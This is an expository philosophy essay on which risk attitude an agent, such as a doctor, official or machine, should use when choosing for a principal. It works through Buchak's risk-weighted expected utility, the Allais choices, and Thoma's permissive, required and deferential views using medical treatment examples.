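# Permissive, required and deferential views of the risk attitude an agent should use for its principal

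## Risk attitudes and the three views of whose attitude an agent should use

Decision theory and ethics both address how much risk an agent should accept when choosing for someone else, called the principal. The agent may be a doctor, an adviser, an official or a machine, and some principals have given no instructions. A chooser's risk attitude is the weight she gives to worse outcomes relative to better ones, beyond their probabilities and values. She is risk-averse if she prefers a sure thing to a gamble of equal expected value, risk-neutral if she is indifferent between them, and risk-seeking if she prefers the gamble.

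Two people can agree on the odds and on the value of each outcome but still have different attitudes to risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes Nate and Kate, who are each planning a dinner out. Both value a meal at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as highly as a meal at a mediocre one. The fashionable restaurant takes no reservations, and both put their chance of getting a table there at about 50%, while the mediocre one can be booked. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant and Kate books the mediocre one, though neither has misjudged the odds. A friend arranging the evening for Kate therefore needs a risk attitude as well as the odds and her ranking of the restaurants, and it is not obvious whether that attitude should be Kate's or the friend's.

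Johanna Thoma (2023), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, sorted the possible views of which risk attitude an agent should use for its principal into three kinds. On the permissive view the agent may use any rational attitude, on the required view it must use one set attitude, and on the deferential view it must use the principal's own. All three presuppose some decision theory.

### Expected utility and risk-weighted expected utility

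Decision theorists give each possible outcome a utility, a number for how much the chooser values it. To find the expected utility of an option, one multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the possible outcomes, pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ, and u(xᵢ) is its utility. Under expected utility theory, a rational chooser takes the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality (roughly, taking suitable means to one's ends) and lists risk aversion among four major challenges to it.

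Richard Pettigrew's *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) describes a choice between two options. One yields 2 units of utility for sure, and the other yields 5 units if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The expected utility of the gamble is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5, which is more than 2, so expected utility theory favours the gamble. Someone who takes the sure 2 may still understand the odds and agree that 5 is two and a half times as good as 2. She gives more weight to the even chance of getting nothing than expected utility theory does. Pettigrew thinks that rationality permits either choice.

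The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, proposes a rule that can represent this person. Her risk-weighted expected utility starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement over it. For a gamble with two outcomes the formula is:

REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

The term u(worse) is the least the chooser can get. The difference in brackets is what she could gain above that minimum, and p is the probability of gaining it. The risk function r turns this probability into a weight between 0 and 1. Buchak requires that r(0) = 0, r(1) = 1, and r never falls as p rises, so a better chance of a good outcome never makes a gamble worse.

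If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility and the chooser is risk-neutral. If r(p) = p², an even chance of the better outcome gets a weight of only 0.25, so the gamble is worth 0 + 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 and the chooser takes the sure 2. In general, the gamble is worth 5 × r(0.5), so a chooser prefers the sure 2 only if r(0.5) is below 0.4. A mildly risk-averse person with r(0.5) = 0.45 values the gamble at 2.25 and still takes it.

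With more than two outcomes the chooser climbs from the worst to the best one step at a time, and weights each step by r of the probability of getting at least that far:

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

A gamble pays 1 unit with probability ½, 2 units with probability ¼ and 4 units with probability ¼. The chooser is certain of 1, has a ½ chance of at least 1 more, and has a ¼ chance of 2 more beyond that. The gamble's expected utility is 1 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 2. With r(p) = p², it is worth 1 + ¼ × 1 + 1/16 × 2 = 1.375.

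### The Allais choices

In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices by cautious people that no adjustment to their utilities can reconcile with expected utility theory. *What Is Risk Aversion?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2017) gives a version with a hundred numbered tickets, one of which is drawn at random.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
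| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people prefer A to B because A guarantees a million and B puts that at risk. They also prefer D to C, because they will probably win nothing either way and may as well try for the larger prize at slightly longer odds.

Now try to find utilities that fit. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers A to B must have u($1m) > 0.89u($1m) + 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0), which simplifies to

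0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0).

If she also prefers D to C, she must have 0.10u($5m) + 0.90u($0) > 0.11u($1m) + 0.89u($0), which simplifies to

0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0) > 0.11u($1m).

These contradict each other whatever the three utilities are. Within each pair in the table, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same on both options, and without that column, the choice between A and B is the same as the choice between C and D. Under expected utility theory's independence axiom, a chooser should ignore whatever two gambles have in common. People who make the Allais choices do not ignore it, because the shared column determines whether a sure million is on offer.

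Buchak's rule can account for most people's preference for A over B and D over C. If u($0) = 0, u($1m) = 1, u($5m) = 2 and r(p) = p², then A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.9901, while C is worth 0.0121 and D is worth 0.02.

A formula can fit the choices without making them rational. Defenders of expected utility theory can still call the choices a mistake, or they can redescribe the outcomes, for instance by counting "nothing, when I could have had a certain million" as worse than plain nothing. According to the review of Buchak's 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she rejects both replies and gives up expected utility theory as the standard for every rational chooser.

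### Rational permissiveness and its limits

Rational permissiveness under risk is the thesis that people who value outcomes alike can rationally differ in their attitudes to risk. Buchak argues for it from the nature of means-ends reasoning. A chooser's utilities record how much she cares about various ends, and her probabilities record how likely she thinks each action is to bring them about. But if one action guarantees something fairly good and another offers a chance of something much better, her utilities and probabilities do not determine which she should choose. She also needs a strategy for pursuing her ends as a whole, and Buchak sees no more reason why rationality should require a single strategy than why it should require a single set of desires. According to Arif Ahmed's review, *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Buchak accepts that maximising expected utility is sufficient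 for rational preference and denies only that it is necessary.

Buchak's constraints on r allow a chooser for whom r(p) = 0 unless p = 1, which means she looks only at the worst outcome of each option. She would take a sure 0.01 units over a 99.9% chance of 5 units with a 0.1% chance of nothing. The constraints also allow the opposite extreme, a chooser who looks only at the best outcome. One might accept that people may run their own lives like this and still object to a doctor who treats patients this way. Writers on choice for others therefore often speak of reasonable risk attitudes, a narrower range than the rational ones. Thoma explains that in Buchak's usage the reasonable range excludes extreme caution and extreme daring. This definition sets no numerical boundary, so two people who accept it can disagree about whether a given attitude is reasonable.

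### Three ways to model a risk attitude

Theorists who accept permissiveness disagree about how to represent risk attitudes mathematically. The most conservative option keeps expected utility theory and represents the attitude by the curvature of the utility function. Suppose that the figures 2, 5 and 0 in Pettigrew's example measure how much a person values the outcomes, and that her utility is the square root of that value. The sure thing then has a utility of about 1.41, and the gamble has an expected utility of ½ × √5, or about 1.12, so she maximises expected utility by taking the sure thing. Thoma notes that this approach keeps all the central axioms of expected utility theory, which is an advantage for anyone who finds them compelling.

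The drawback is that utility now mixes how much a person values money with their attitude to risk. In Buchak's example, Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy a second $50 as much as the first, but he wants to be sure of having something. Both prefer $50 to a coin flip between $0 and $100. A bent utility function describes them in the same way, although only Alice cares less about the second $50.

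A bent utility function also has implausible implications for larger bets. In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin proved that if such a function explains why someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich or poor she was, then she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all. Hardly anyone would refuse every such bet. The bent function also cannot represent the Allais choices, because it remains within expected utility theory.

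Buchak uses utility to measure only value and represents risk attitude with a separate function, r. Stefánsson and Bradley agree with her that disliking risk is different from caring less about a second $50, but they reject a risk function independent of the function that represents a person's desires. Buchak says that r represents neither a belief nor a desire, only how a person structures the pursuit of her aims. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that risk aversion is a desire on the usual account, because a risk-averse person would rather have $5 than a bet worth $5 on average, and she tries to make the world fit that wish by refusing bets and hedging the ones she has. Bottomley and Williamson (2023), in *Rational risk-aversion*, agree with Buchak that expected utility theory is too restrictive, but argue that no existing alternative, including hers, handles risk adequately.

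Stefánsson and Bradley's remedy is to attach utilities to chances as well as to outcomes. A person can then value a half chance of $100 in its own right. If every dollar matters equally to her but she wants that chance less than she wants $50, she is averse to the risk itself. In their earlier paper, *How valuable are chances?* (2015), they had argued that rationality does not require a person to value chances in proportion to their size. Their model also lets a person's risk attitude vary with the good at stake. A professional gambler may be risk-neutral about money in the casino but extremely cautious about his health, so an agent who had watched him gamble would know little about how he wants a doctor to treat him.

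Paul Weirich (2020), in *Rational responses to risks*, distinguishes the chance of a bad event from the volatility of an act's possible outcomes. He allows a person to dislike an act's riskiness for its own sake, and combines this dislike with the expected utility of the act's ordinary outcomes. According to Thoma, Weirich allows different degrees of risk aversion but rules out risk-seeking. A view that lets the agent use "any rational attitude" therefore gives it less freedom under Weirich's theory than under Buchak's.

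Thoma thinks that when choosing on behalf of others, it matters a great deal whether a risk attitude is instrumental (a way of pursuing what one values) or non-instrumental (a liking or dislike of the risk itself).

### The case for risk neutrality alone

The opposing view is that a rational person must be risk-neutral about value. Clatterbuck and colleagues find two general kinds of argument for maximising expected utility, one from axioms and one from the long run.

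The axiomatic argument starts from axioms that seem to bind any rational person, such as transitivity (if she prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z) and independence. Someone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms provably maximises the expectation of some utility function. Anyone who accepts the axioms must reject the Allais choices. But the argument does not establish risk neutrality, because the person with the square-root utility function satisfies every axiom and still takes a sure 2 over an even chance of 5. Reaching neutrality requires the further premise that utility measures only the value of outcomes, which a permissivist who prefers the square-root function will deny.

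*Risk*, a chapter of course notes on decision theory, argues more directly that an adequate rule should take account of every outcome an act might have and weigh each in proportion to its probability. The first requirement counts against a chooser who looks only at the worst case, but not against someone with r(p) = p², who takes account of every outcome and gives more weight to a likelier gain. She departs only from strict proportion, and the dispute is over whether rationality requires it.

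Michael Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* develops the long-run argument more carefully. In his example, an avalanche has trapped ten hikers, and a rescue leader can either save four for certain or try a plan with an even chance of saving all ten and an even chance of saving nobody. Many people would save the four. But if rescuers face a hundred independent choices like this one, always choosing the risky plan has about a 2.8% chance of saving no more people than always choosing the safe one. The expected number of people saved grows in proportion to the number of gambles, while the spread around it grows only with the square root of the number of gambles. Almost everyone would therefore prefer the risky plan as a policy, including people who would refuse it as a single gamble.

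Because few decisions repeat exactly, Zhao considers long series of different choices, in each of which one option has the higher expected value. He argues that all but extraordinarily risk-averse people would want to take that option every time. He then argues that we should judge a single choice by the best policy for the series it belongs to, either the choices of one lifetime or those of all agents together. He concludes that we should maximise expected moral value on each occasion. The exception for the extraordinarily risk-averse is small. It covers, for example, someone who would rather lose $5 for certain than face a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10.

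Zhao's argument is serious, but it concerns what morality requires, not whether risk aversion is irrational. He grants that fully rational people may differ over a single gamble. Someone could therefore accept both his conclusion and rational permissiveness, and would then hold a required view with risk neutrality as the standard. The argument also depends on the risks being independent. If a single coin toss decided all hundred rescues, the policy would be as frightening as the single gamble, on a larger scale. And a principal who faces one grave choice may have no long run of her own in which a bad result averages out, since the series that makes the gamble attractive may consist mostly of other people's gambles.

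Some have read a related argument, about a person who turns down an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, as proof that even moderate risk aversion is irrational. Stefánsson (2018), in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, reconstructs the argument from axioms and concludes that it depends on an assumption that those who think risk aversion can be rational have reason to doubt. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that most people are at least somewhat risk-averse in most situations. This doesn't settle whether risk aversion is rational, but it does mean that agents will often choose for principals who are not risk-neutral.

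### Permissive, required and deferential

Thoma states her three views for a simple case with one principal, whom she calls the patient. The agent knows the principal's risk attitude, values the outcomes as the principal does and assigns the same probabilities. If the two would still choose differently, they must differ in their attitudes to risk.

On the permissive view, the agent may use any rationally permissible risk attitude, and its own is one it is free to use. On the required view, there is a specific risk attitude that the agent must use, whatever its own or the principal's happens to be. On the deferential view, the agent should use the principal's risk attitude where it knows it, or otherwise its best guess after taking reasonable steps to find out. Pettigrew's choice between a sure 2 and an even chance of 5 separates them:

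| View | If the principal is risk-averse, with r(p) = p² | If the principal is risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Either option | Either option |
| Required (risk neutrality) | The gamble | The gamble |
| Required (risk aversion, with r(p) = p²) | The sure thing | The sure thing |
| Deferential | The sure thing | The gamble |

The required view has several versions, which differ over which attitude the agent must use. Lisa Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, identifies two dominant positions in the literature, one on which the agent must maximise expected utility and one on which it must choose with risk aversion. Hecht thinks that a riskier choice is sometimes permissible. There are also mixed views. Under Buchak's risk principle, for example, the agent defers to the principal's attitude if it knows it, and otherwise uses the most risk-averse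 reasonable one. Buchak was still developing the idea in a July 2026 conference talk, where she connected risky choice for another person to the problem of distributing benefits and burdens across people, and derived from this a schema for both known and unknown attitudes.

Unlike its rivals, the permissive view depends on rational permissiveness. If risk neutrality were the only rational attitude, an agent allowed to use any rational attitude would have to be risk-neutral, and the permissive view would become a required view. Thoma points out that the choice between the required and deferential views would remain. A principal might be risk-averse and, on this assumption, irrational, and the agent would still have to decide whether to respect her preference or override it.

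A person can think that many risk attitudes are rational and still hold that morality requires one of them for choices that affect others, but she owes some explanation of why. Pettigrew raises this challenge for utilitarians, who hold that the best action produces the most total welfare and who usually tell us to maximise expected total welfare. He asks why morality should require us to maximise expectations if rationality does not. He holds that the risk attitudes of the people affected should determine which attitude we use.

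The strength of any duty to defer may also depend on what "on behalf of" means. A proxy makes a choice that the principal would ordinarily make herself. For example, a next of kin who decides on treatment for an unconscious relative is a proxy, and may even have the relative's instructions. An official who writes safety regulations or decides which medical research to fund should aim to serve the interests of the people affected, but the choice was never theirs to make individually. The same doctor can act in both roles, first when deciding for a patient who cannot speak and later when helping to divide up the hospital's drug budget. Thoma suggests that requirements of deference may well be stronger for the proxy.

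## Choosing a treatment for a patient whose risk attitude is known

In the main example in Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, a patient has a life-threatening condition with two possible treatments. Neither affects her quality of life, and she values each of her remaining years equally. Treatment 1 is certain to shorten her life by 2 years. Treatment 2 has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise won't shorten it at all. Suppose a doctor has to choose for her, and the doctor knows her attitude to risk and shares her view of the odds and the outcomes.

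The expected loss under Treatment 2 is 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 years. This is slightly less than 2, so a risk-neutral chooser takes Treatment 2. To apply Buchak's rule, count each lost year as −1. The worst result of Treatment 2 is then −18, and there is a 0.9 probability of doing 18 better than that:

REU(Treatment 2) = −18 + r(0.9) × 18

If the patient's risk function is r(p) = p², then r(0.9) = 0.81 and Treatment 2 is worth −3.42. Treatment 1 is worth −2, so she prefers it. She would give up 3 years for certain to avoid Treatment 2. The two treatments are equally good when r(0.9) = 8/9, or about 0.889. A risk-neutral person has r(0.9) = 0.9, so even a slight aversion to risk would change the choice.

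Real treatments also affect quality of life, so health economists measure outcomes in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as less than a year in good health. The example works the same way if the possible losses are 2 and 18 QALYs.

Suppose the patient has r(p) = p² and the doctor is risk-neutral. On the deferential view, he must give her Treatment 1. On the permissive view, he may give her either treatment, even Treatment 2, which he would choose for himself but knows she would refuse. If the required attitude is risk neutrality, he must give her Treatment 2. If it is risk aversion at least as strong as hers, he must give her Treatment 1, but he would have to do the same for a patient who wanted to take the gamble.

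A mismatch between treatment and risk attitude is worse for some patients than for others. A risk-neutral patient who gets Treatment 1 loses only 0.2 expected years. For a patient with r(p) = p², getting Treatment 2 instead of Treatment 1 is as bad, by her own weighting, as losing 1.42 years for certain. One of the main disagreements between the three views is whether her own weighting is the right measure of what is good for her.

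### How a doctor could learn a patient's risk attitude

Thoma stipulates that the doctor knows the patient's risk attitude. Buchak (2016), in *Why high-risk, non-expected-utility-maximizing gambles can be rational and beneficial*, describes how one might find it out. The difficulty is in separating how much a patient values various states of health from how she approaches gambles between them.

Buchak's most formal method begins with matching trade-offs. Suppose a man does not know whether he has HIV. A treatment would reduce the number of pills he must take each day if he has it, but would give him two weeks of severe flu-like symptoms if he does not. If he is only just willing to run this risk to go from six pills a day to three, and only just willing to run it to go from two to one, the two reductions matter equally to him. Once the researcher knows his utilities, she can assess his risk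 attitude from the size of the losses he will accept. Someone with the same utilities who would risk two months of symptoms for the same reduction is more risk-averse, because he gives up more in the better case (not having HIV) to improve the worse one.

Finding out a patient's risk attitude this way takes many questions. A researcher could also ask the patient which risks he has taken in the past year and whether he stands by them, ask his spouse or physician, or watch him make simple choices. Buchak cautions that the questions should be about health, not money, and that their wording can change the answers. A man with HIV, for example, may think of a treatment as recovering what he has lost or as improving on his present state, and he should say which description he endorses.

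The standard gamble, a popular way of measuring the value of a health state, is no use here. An interviewer looks for the probability p at which a person is indifferent between living in that state for certain and a gamble that gives full health with probability p and death otherwise. The interviewer records p as the value of the state, which is correct only if the person is risk-neutral. A patient with r(p) = p² who values the state at 0.81 will be indifferent at p = 0.9, so the interviewer will record 0.9. A doctor who relied on that figure would overestimate how highly the patient values the state, because the figure also reflects her caution about gambles.

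### The argument from the patient's interests

There are two main arguments for deference, and Buchak's paper gives the fullest version of the one based on the patient's interests. In some early trials of possible HIV cures, the medical risks to participants seem to outweigh the likely benefits, but people volunteer anyway. They may value helping research, or they may overestimate their chance of a cure. But a volunteer could also judge the odds correctly and give more weight to the good outcome than an expected-utility maximiser would.

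Suppose a trial offers a 10% chance of a gain worth 10 units and a 90% chance of a loss worth 2, and staying out is worth 0. The trial's expected utility is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. Its risk-weighted expected utility is −2 + r(0.1) × 12, where r(0.1) is the weight a person gives the best tenth of the possibilities. In one of Buchak's illustrations, a risk-inclined person gives them a weight of 0.2, which makes this trial worth +0.4. A risk-averse person who gives them a weight of 0.01 would value it at −1.88.

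Buchak argues that joining can be in the first person's best interests. She thinks he is as entitled to decide how much risk to accept as he is to decide whether he cares more about living long or keeping his physical abilities. If neither option is better however things turn out, she says, we cannot tell which is in a person's interests without knowing his attitude to risk. She proposes that researchers should enrol people only in trials that have positive risk-weighted expected utility given their own reasonable attitudes to risk. This rule lets some people into trials that the usual standard would close to them, but keeps others out. Ethics committees would ask whether some reasonable people would take part, and researchers would screen out volunteers who were too risk-averse for the trial.

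According to this argument, Treatment 1 is better for the patient with r(p) = p² and Treatment 2 is better for a risk-neutral patient, even though the same years are at stake and matter equally to both. If a doctor should do what is in his patient's interests, he should defer to the patient's risk attitude.

In a trial, the volunteer chooses for himself and the researcher only has to let him, whereas in Thoma's case the doctor makes the choice. We could have good reasons to let people take risks that we shouldn't take for them. But this difference doesn't affect Buchak's central premise, which is only about what is good for a person.

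Buchak argues that a doctor can learn from medical evidence how probable each outcome is under each treatment, and so which gamble the patient faces, but not how much risk is worth taking. This is her reply to doctors who may object that they know more than their patients. In Thoma's case the doctor and the patient already agree on the odds, so the doctor's expertise gives him no reason to override the patient.

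Another objection arises when a doctor treats many patients. If a thousand patients like Thoma's face independent risks, they will lose 2,000 years in total under Treatment 1 and about 1,800 under Treatment 2. The doctor can therefore be fairly confident that they will lose fewer years as a group if he ignores their caution. Buchak considers the reverse case, in which a researcher's subjects are all risk-inclined and will do worse on average if he lets them gamble. She answers that what matters is how each subject fares, since each has only one life and nobody lives the average one.

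This is a fair answer to someone who cares only about the average. It is less persuasive against Zhao's argument that we should judge single choices by the best policy for a series, because Zhao expects nearly everyone to favour the policy. Still, the 200 years saved are not spread evenly. Compared with Treatment 1, about 900 of the patients would each gain 2 years, and about 100 would each lose 16.

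Buchak concludes that we cannot keep people out of a trial merely because it has negative expected utility. She leaves open whether there are other reasons to restrict risky trials, such as fairness between groups. For example, men tend to be more risk-seeking than women, so a rule of deference might lead more men to volunteer and bear the burdens.

### The argument from autonomy

The other argument for deference appeals to respect for the patient's autonomy. She should decide how to weigh two certain years against a small chance of losing eighteen, and a doctor who decides for her treats her as unfit to do so. Thoma finds versions of this argument in work by Julian Jonker and in Hecht's claim that failing to defer would be objectionably paternalistic.

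This argument does not require Treatment 1 to be better for the patient. People have a right to make many decisions that are not the best for them, and overriding such a decision may wrong them even if it leaves them better off. The argument is usually limited to choices that do not clearly conflict with the patient's interests. The choice in Thoma's example easily meets this condition, because the two treatments differ by only a fifth of a year in expectation.

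The two arguments can lead to different advice. If a patient is so cautious that his attitude to risk falls outside the reasonable range, Buchak's rule no longer requires the doctor to follow it, but someone who accepts the autonomy argument might still want the doctor to do so if the harm were small. The autonomy argument also applies more readily to proxies than to officials.

### Not on my watch

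Buchak thinks we take ourselves to be required to defer to a person's risk attitude when we know it. Luc Bovens disagrees in *Concerns for the Poorly Off in Ordering Risky Prospects* (2014). He thinks it is perfectly reasonable to choose more cautiously for others than they would for themselves, even if their own choices would be ideally rational and fully informed.

Bovens's reason is that good people find it harder to accept losses they have caused to others than losses they have brought on themselves. Someone who gambles with her own health and loses can take responsibility for it. Bovens imagines a planner who understands why people want to take a risk, and might take it in their position, but says he can't let such bad outcomes "happen on my watch". Bovens thinks this makes the more cautious choice permissible but not obligatory.

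He also gives this extra caution a mathematical form. Suppose that a person faces an even chance of 16 or 4 units of utility, on a scale that already reflects her own attitude to risk. She is indifferent between this gamble and 10 units for certain. A planner with no additional caution values the gamble at 10 on her behalf, and one who thinks only of the worst case values it at 4. An intermediate planner might average the square roots and square the result:

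(½√16 + ½√4)² = 9

Bovens would therefore give her a sure 9.5 although she would rather have the gamble. He is arguing against Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve, who think a planner has strong reason to agree with her.

Bovens, in *The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others*, applies the argument to obstetrics. Erin Johnson and Marit Rehavi found in 2016 that mothers who were doctors had fewer unscheduled caesarean sections than other mothers. A caesarean is often safer when there are complications during a birth, but recovery takes longer. Bovens suggests that an obstetrician treating another doctor sees himself as carrying out her decision and so adopts her attitude to risk, while with other patients he makes the decision himself and is more cautious.

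This is weak evidence for his account, as he partly acknowledges. Caesareans also pay better, and obstetricians may be less afraid that a fellow doctor will sue them. Bovens notes that the difference disappears in hospitals where obstetricians receive a fixed salary, which favours the financial explanation. An obstetrician may also know more about another doctor's attitude to risk. In any case, the example could show at most that obstetricians behave this way, and the question is whether it is permissible for them to do so.

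Bovens's permission also depends on whether the doctor is deciding for the patient or carrying out her decision. If Thoma's patient has asked for Treatment 2 and the doctor is acting on her request, his position seems closer to that of the obstetrician treating a colleague. Bovens's argument applies best when the doctor knows what the patient would want but makes the decision himself.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve support their objection with the example of a family choosing between living in town and living in the country. Their child has an even chance of being disabled. A disabled child would have a utility of 0.1 in town and 0 in the country, and a healthy child would have 0.8 in town and 1 in the country. The country has the higher expected utility, at 0.5 against 0.45, so Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the parents of an only child should move there, which is what the child would choose if rational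 and well informed. Bovens thinks the parents are permitted to choose the town. He points out that if they moved to the country with two children who both turned out disabled, the children could complain that their parents should have given that possibility more weight. But the parents could answer that they took the risk the children would have taken. The complaint is strongest if one already thinks parents should be more cautious than their children would be.

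Thoma objects that it would be more natural to count the agent's distress among the outcomes. Suppose the doctor's distress if his patient lost 18 years would be as bad as the loss of d more years. The expected loss from Treatment 2 is then 0.1 × (18 + d) years. If d is greater than 2, this is more than 2 years, and a risk-neutral doctor would choose Treatment 1. However, he would be choosing partly for his own sake, and Bovens means to defend a cautious attitude in choices made for someone else.

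Thoma therefore takes our sense that the agent's feelings are fitting as a possible sign, instead, that the choice of risk attitude is up to the agent. But if it is up to him, it is unclear why he may depart from the patient's risk attitude only by being more cautious. An agent acting for someone in a desperate situation might be equally unable to live with having denied her a chance of a minimally decent life.

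I think this is the more serious objection. If Bovens keeps the permission one-sided, so that we may choose safer options for others than they would like but not riskier ones, he needs a reason why an agent should feel worse about causing a loss than about withholding a chance. Buchak denies that there is one. She argues that we cannot justify taking away someone's chance of a good outcome to protect her from a bad one if she does not want the protection. If Bovens drops the restriction, he arrives at the full permissive view, which allows the doctor to give Treatment 2 to a patient who is afraid of it. An argument from the conscience of good people seems a strange way to reach that conclusion.

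### Winning a gamble that the patient would have refused

Buchak and Bovens have opposite intuitions about whether to defer to a patient's known risk attitude, and Thoma concludes that appealing to intuition will do little to settle the question. Experiments on choosing for others don't show that people consistently defer, either. Thoma instead asks why we should defer to people about anything, and whether those reasons also apply to their risk attitudes.

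When no risk is involved, there are two kinds of reason to defer to what a patient values. The first concerns her welfare, since her desires or judgements may determine what is good for her or may be the best evidence of it. The second concerns what the agent owes her, whether or not deference makes her better off. This includes respect for her autonomy and, for governments, a duty to stay neutral between conceptions of a good life.

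To see whether these reasons extend to risk, suppose the doctor gives Treatment 2 to the patient who would have chosen Treatment 1. By luck she loses no years, whereas she would have lost two with Treatment 1. Thoma asks whether this outcome fails to serve her ends in any sense.

The answer depends on whether her risk attitude was instrumental. If it was, it was only her way of pursuing years of life. She would have pursued them differently, but she got everything she wanted. If it was non-instrumental, she also cared about the chances themselves. The doctor put 18 years of her life at stake, which she wanted to avoid.

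Goldschmidt and Nissan-Rozen (2020) show in *The intrinsic value of risky prospects* that, in Stefánsson and Bradley's framework, the value of a gamble is the sum of an instrumental part, which comes only from its possible outcomes, and an intrinsic part. This division makes it easier to see what the patient may have lost. Suppose the instrumental value of Treatment 2 is −1.8 and she dislikes being exposed to the risk as much as losing half a year. The total is −2.3, so she prefers Treatment 1. If the doctor overrides her and the gamble succeeds, she loses no years but has still been exposed to the risk, which she counts as −0.5. She has a real complaint, though she is better off than she would have been with Treatment 1. The test therefore shows whether she lost anything she valued, but not that she lost more than she gained.

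Thoma thinks that if risk attitudes are non-instrumental, the usual reasons for deference plausibly extend to them. A patient's desires about chances are then as much a part of what she cares about as her desires about years of life. They would therefore count whether her desires determine her good or are evidence of it. Respect for her autonomy would also cover them, since it would be arbitrary to respect only her desires about final outcomes.

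If risk attitudes are instrumental, the welfare argument fails. A doctor who gives this patient Treatment 2 is pursuing what the patient values, by a method that many reasonable people would use. On the theories of welfare that Thoma considers, a patient's good depends on her ends or is best known through them, so her way of pursuing those ends adds nothing for the doctor to promote.

This creates a difficulty for Buchak, because she holds both that risk attitudes are instrumental and that they help determine a person's interests. She could reply that the doctor has to choose between a certain loss and a gamble before anyone knows which would give the patient the longer life. To judge which is better for the patient, he needs some way of weighing the possibilities. If no weighting is correct for everyone, the patient's own seems the natural one to use.

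Even when a patient's risk attitude is known, other reasonable attitudes may also matter in choosing her treatment. In an unpublished handout from 2021, which Thoma cites, Jacob Nebel and Buchak develop an account on which one gamble is better for a person than another only if all reasonable risk attitudes agree that it is. If they disagree, it is indeterminate which gamble is better for her, whatever her own attitude is. This seems hard to reconcile with Buchak's argument about HIV trials, in which the volunteer's own attitude determines what is in his interests.

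Suppose that reasonable values of r(0.9) run from 0.7 to 0.95. The handout's account does not supply these figures, and any precise boundary would be disputable. If Treatment 2 carried a 10% chance of losing 5 years, even the most cautious reasonable person would value it at −5 + 0.7 × 5 = −1.5, so it would be better for every patient than Treatment 1's certain loss of 2 years. If the possible loss were 60 years, even the boldest reasonable person would value Treatment 2 at −60 + 0.95 × 60 = −3, so Treatment 1 would be better for everyone. At 18 years, the values run from −5.4 to −0.9, so reasonable people disagree, and on this account there is no fact about which treatment is better for the patient.

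When it is indeterminate which treatment is better for the patient, her welfare gives the doctor no reason either to defer to her or to override her. Even a modest reason to respect her wishes might then be enough to decide the matter, so much depends on whether respect for autonomy gives the doctor such a reason.

### Habits, character and resolutions

Thoma doubts that respect for a person requires following his risk attitude when that attitude is merely instrumental. She imagines a shopper who habitually takes the left of two identical heads of lettuce, though either would do. A friend who shops for him and takes the one on the right does not disrespect him. Even he has no good reason to stick to his habit. If risk attitudes were habits of this sort for choosing between acceptable means, an agent could ignore them too.

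The comparison seems unfair to most patients. The shopper has nothing important at stake in which lettuce he gets, while Thoma's patient might lose 18 years. She may also have thought hard about the choice and be able to explain it. Murray and Buchak (2019) argue in *Risk and motivation* that we need to settle our risk attitudes before we can make most decisions, not just to break ties. They connect this with the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea of self-governing policies, which people adopt to settle questions that their values leave open.

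A risk attitude would then resemble a resolution more than a habit. Thoma grants that there may be some rational pressure on a person to keep her own resolutions, but doubts that it extends to someone acting for her. In Bratman's recent work, this pressure comes from the aim of governing oneself. The doctor is not governing himself when he treats the patient, so her resolution does not bind him the way it binds her.

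This is right but incomplete, because an agent can have a reason to respect a resolution that he is not rationally bound to keep. If a friend has resolved to walk to work every day, I don't have to walk to work, but I should hesitate before ordering her a taxi, because it is her life and she has decided how to live it. Thoma's argument shows that the doctor does not share the patient's reason for following her resolution, but it leaves open whether he has a different reason, based on respect for her.

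Risk attitudes might also matter because they are part of a person's character. Buchak suggests that we can think of the risk function as measuring how someone trades off the virtues of prudence and venturesomeness. A patient who has been careful all her life may feel that a reckless decision made in her name is not hers, even if it turns out well. Thoma allows that risk attitudes could be important to a person's identity in this way, and that this might support a requirement of deference.

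Her more general worry is that people may not want their agents to share their risk attitudes. A cautious person might welcome, or at least tolerate, a bolder agent. For example, a patient may be too nervous to choose Treatment 2 herself and be relieved when the doctor chooses it for her. But any patient would generally want an agent to pursue her ends. If she cares about living longer, she can hardly be content with a doctor who doesn't try to extend her life.

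The example counts against automatically copying a patient's risk attitude, but I don't think it counts against deference as such. If this patient wants a bolder agent, a doctor who respects her autonomy should be bolder. He would be deferring to her view about how others should choose for her, which can differ both from how she would choose and from the attitude she wishes she had. Under the deferential view as Thoma defines it, he should use the patient's own risk attitude. An autonomy theorist would do better to say that he should use the attitude she wants him to use, which is usually her own.

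### Telling the two kinds of attitude apart

Thoma's distinction matters most for the welfare argument and less for the autonomy argument, which is secure in the non-instrumental case and uncertain, though not refuted, in the instrumental case.

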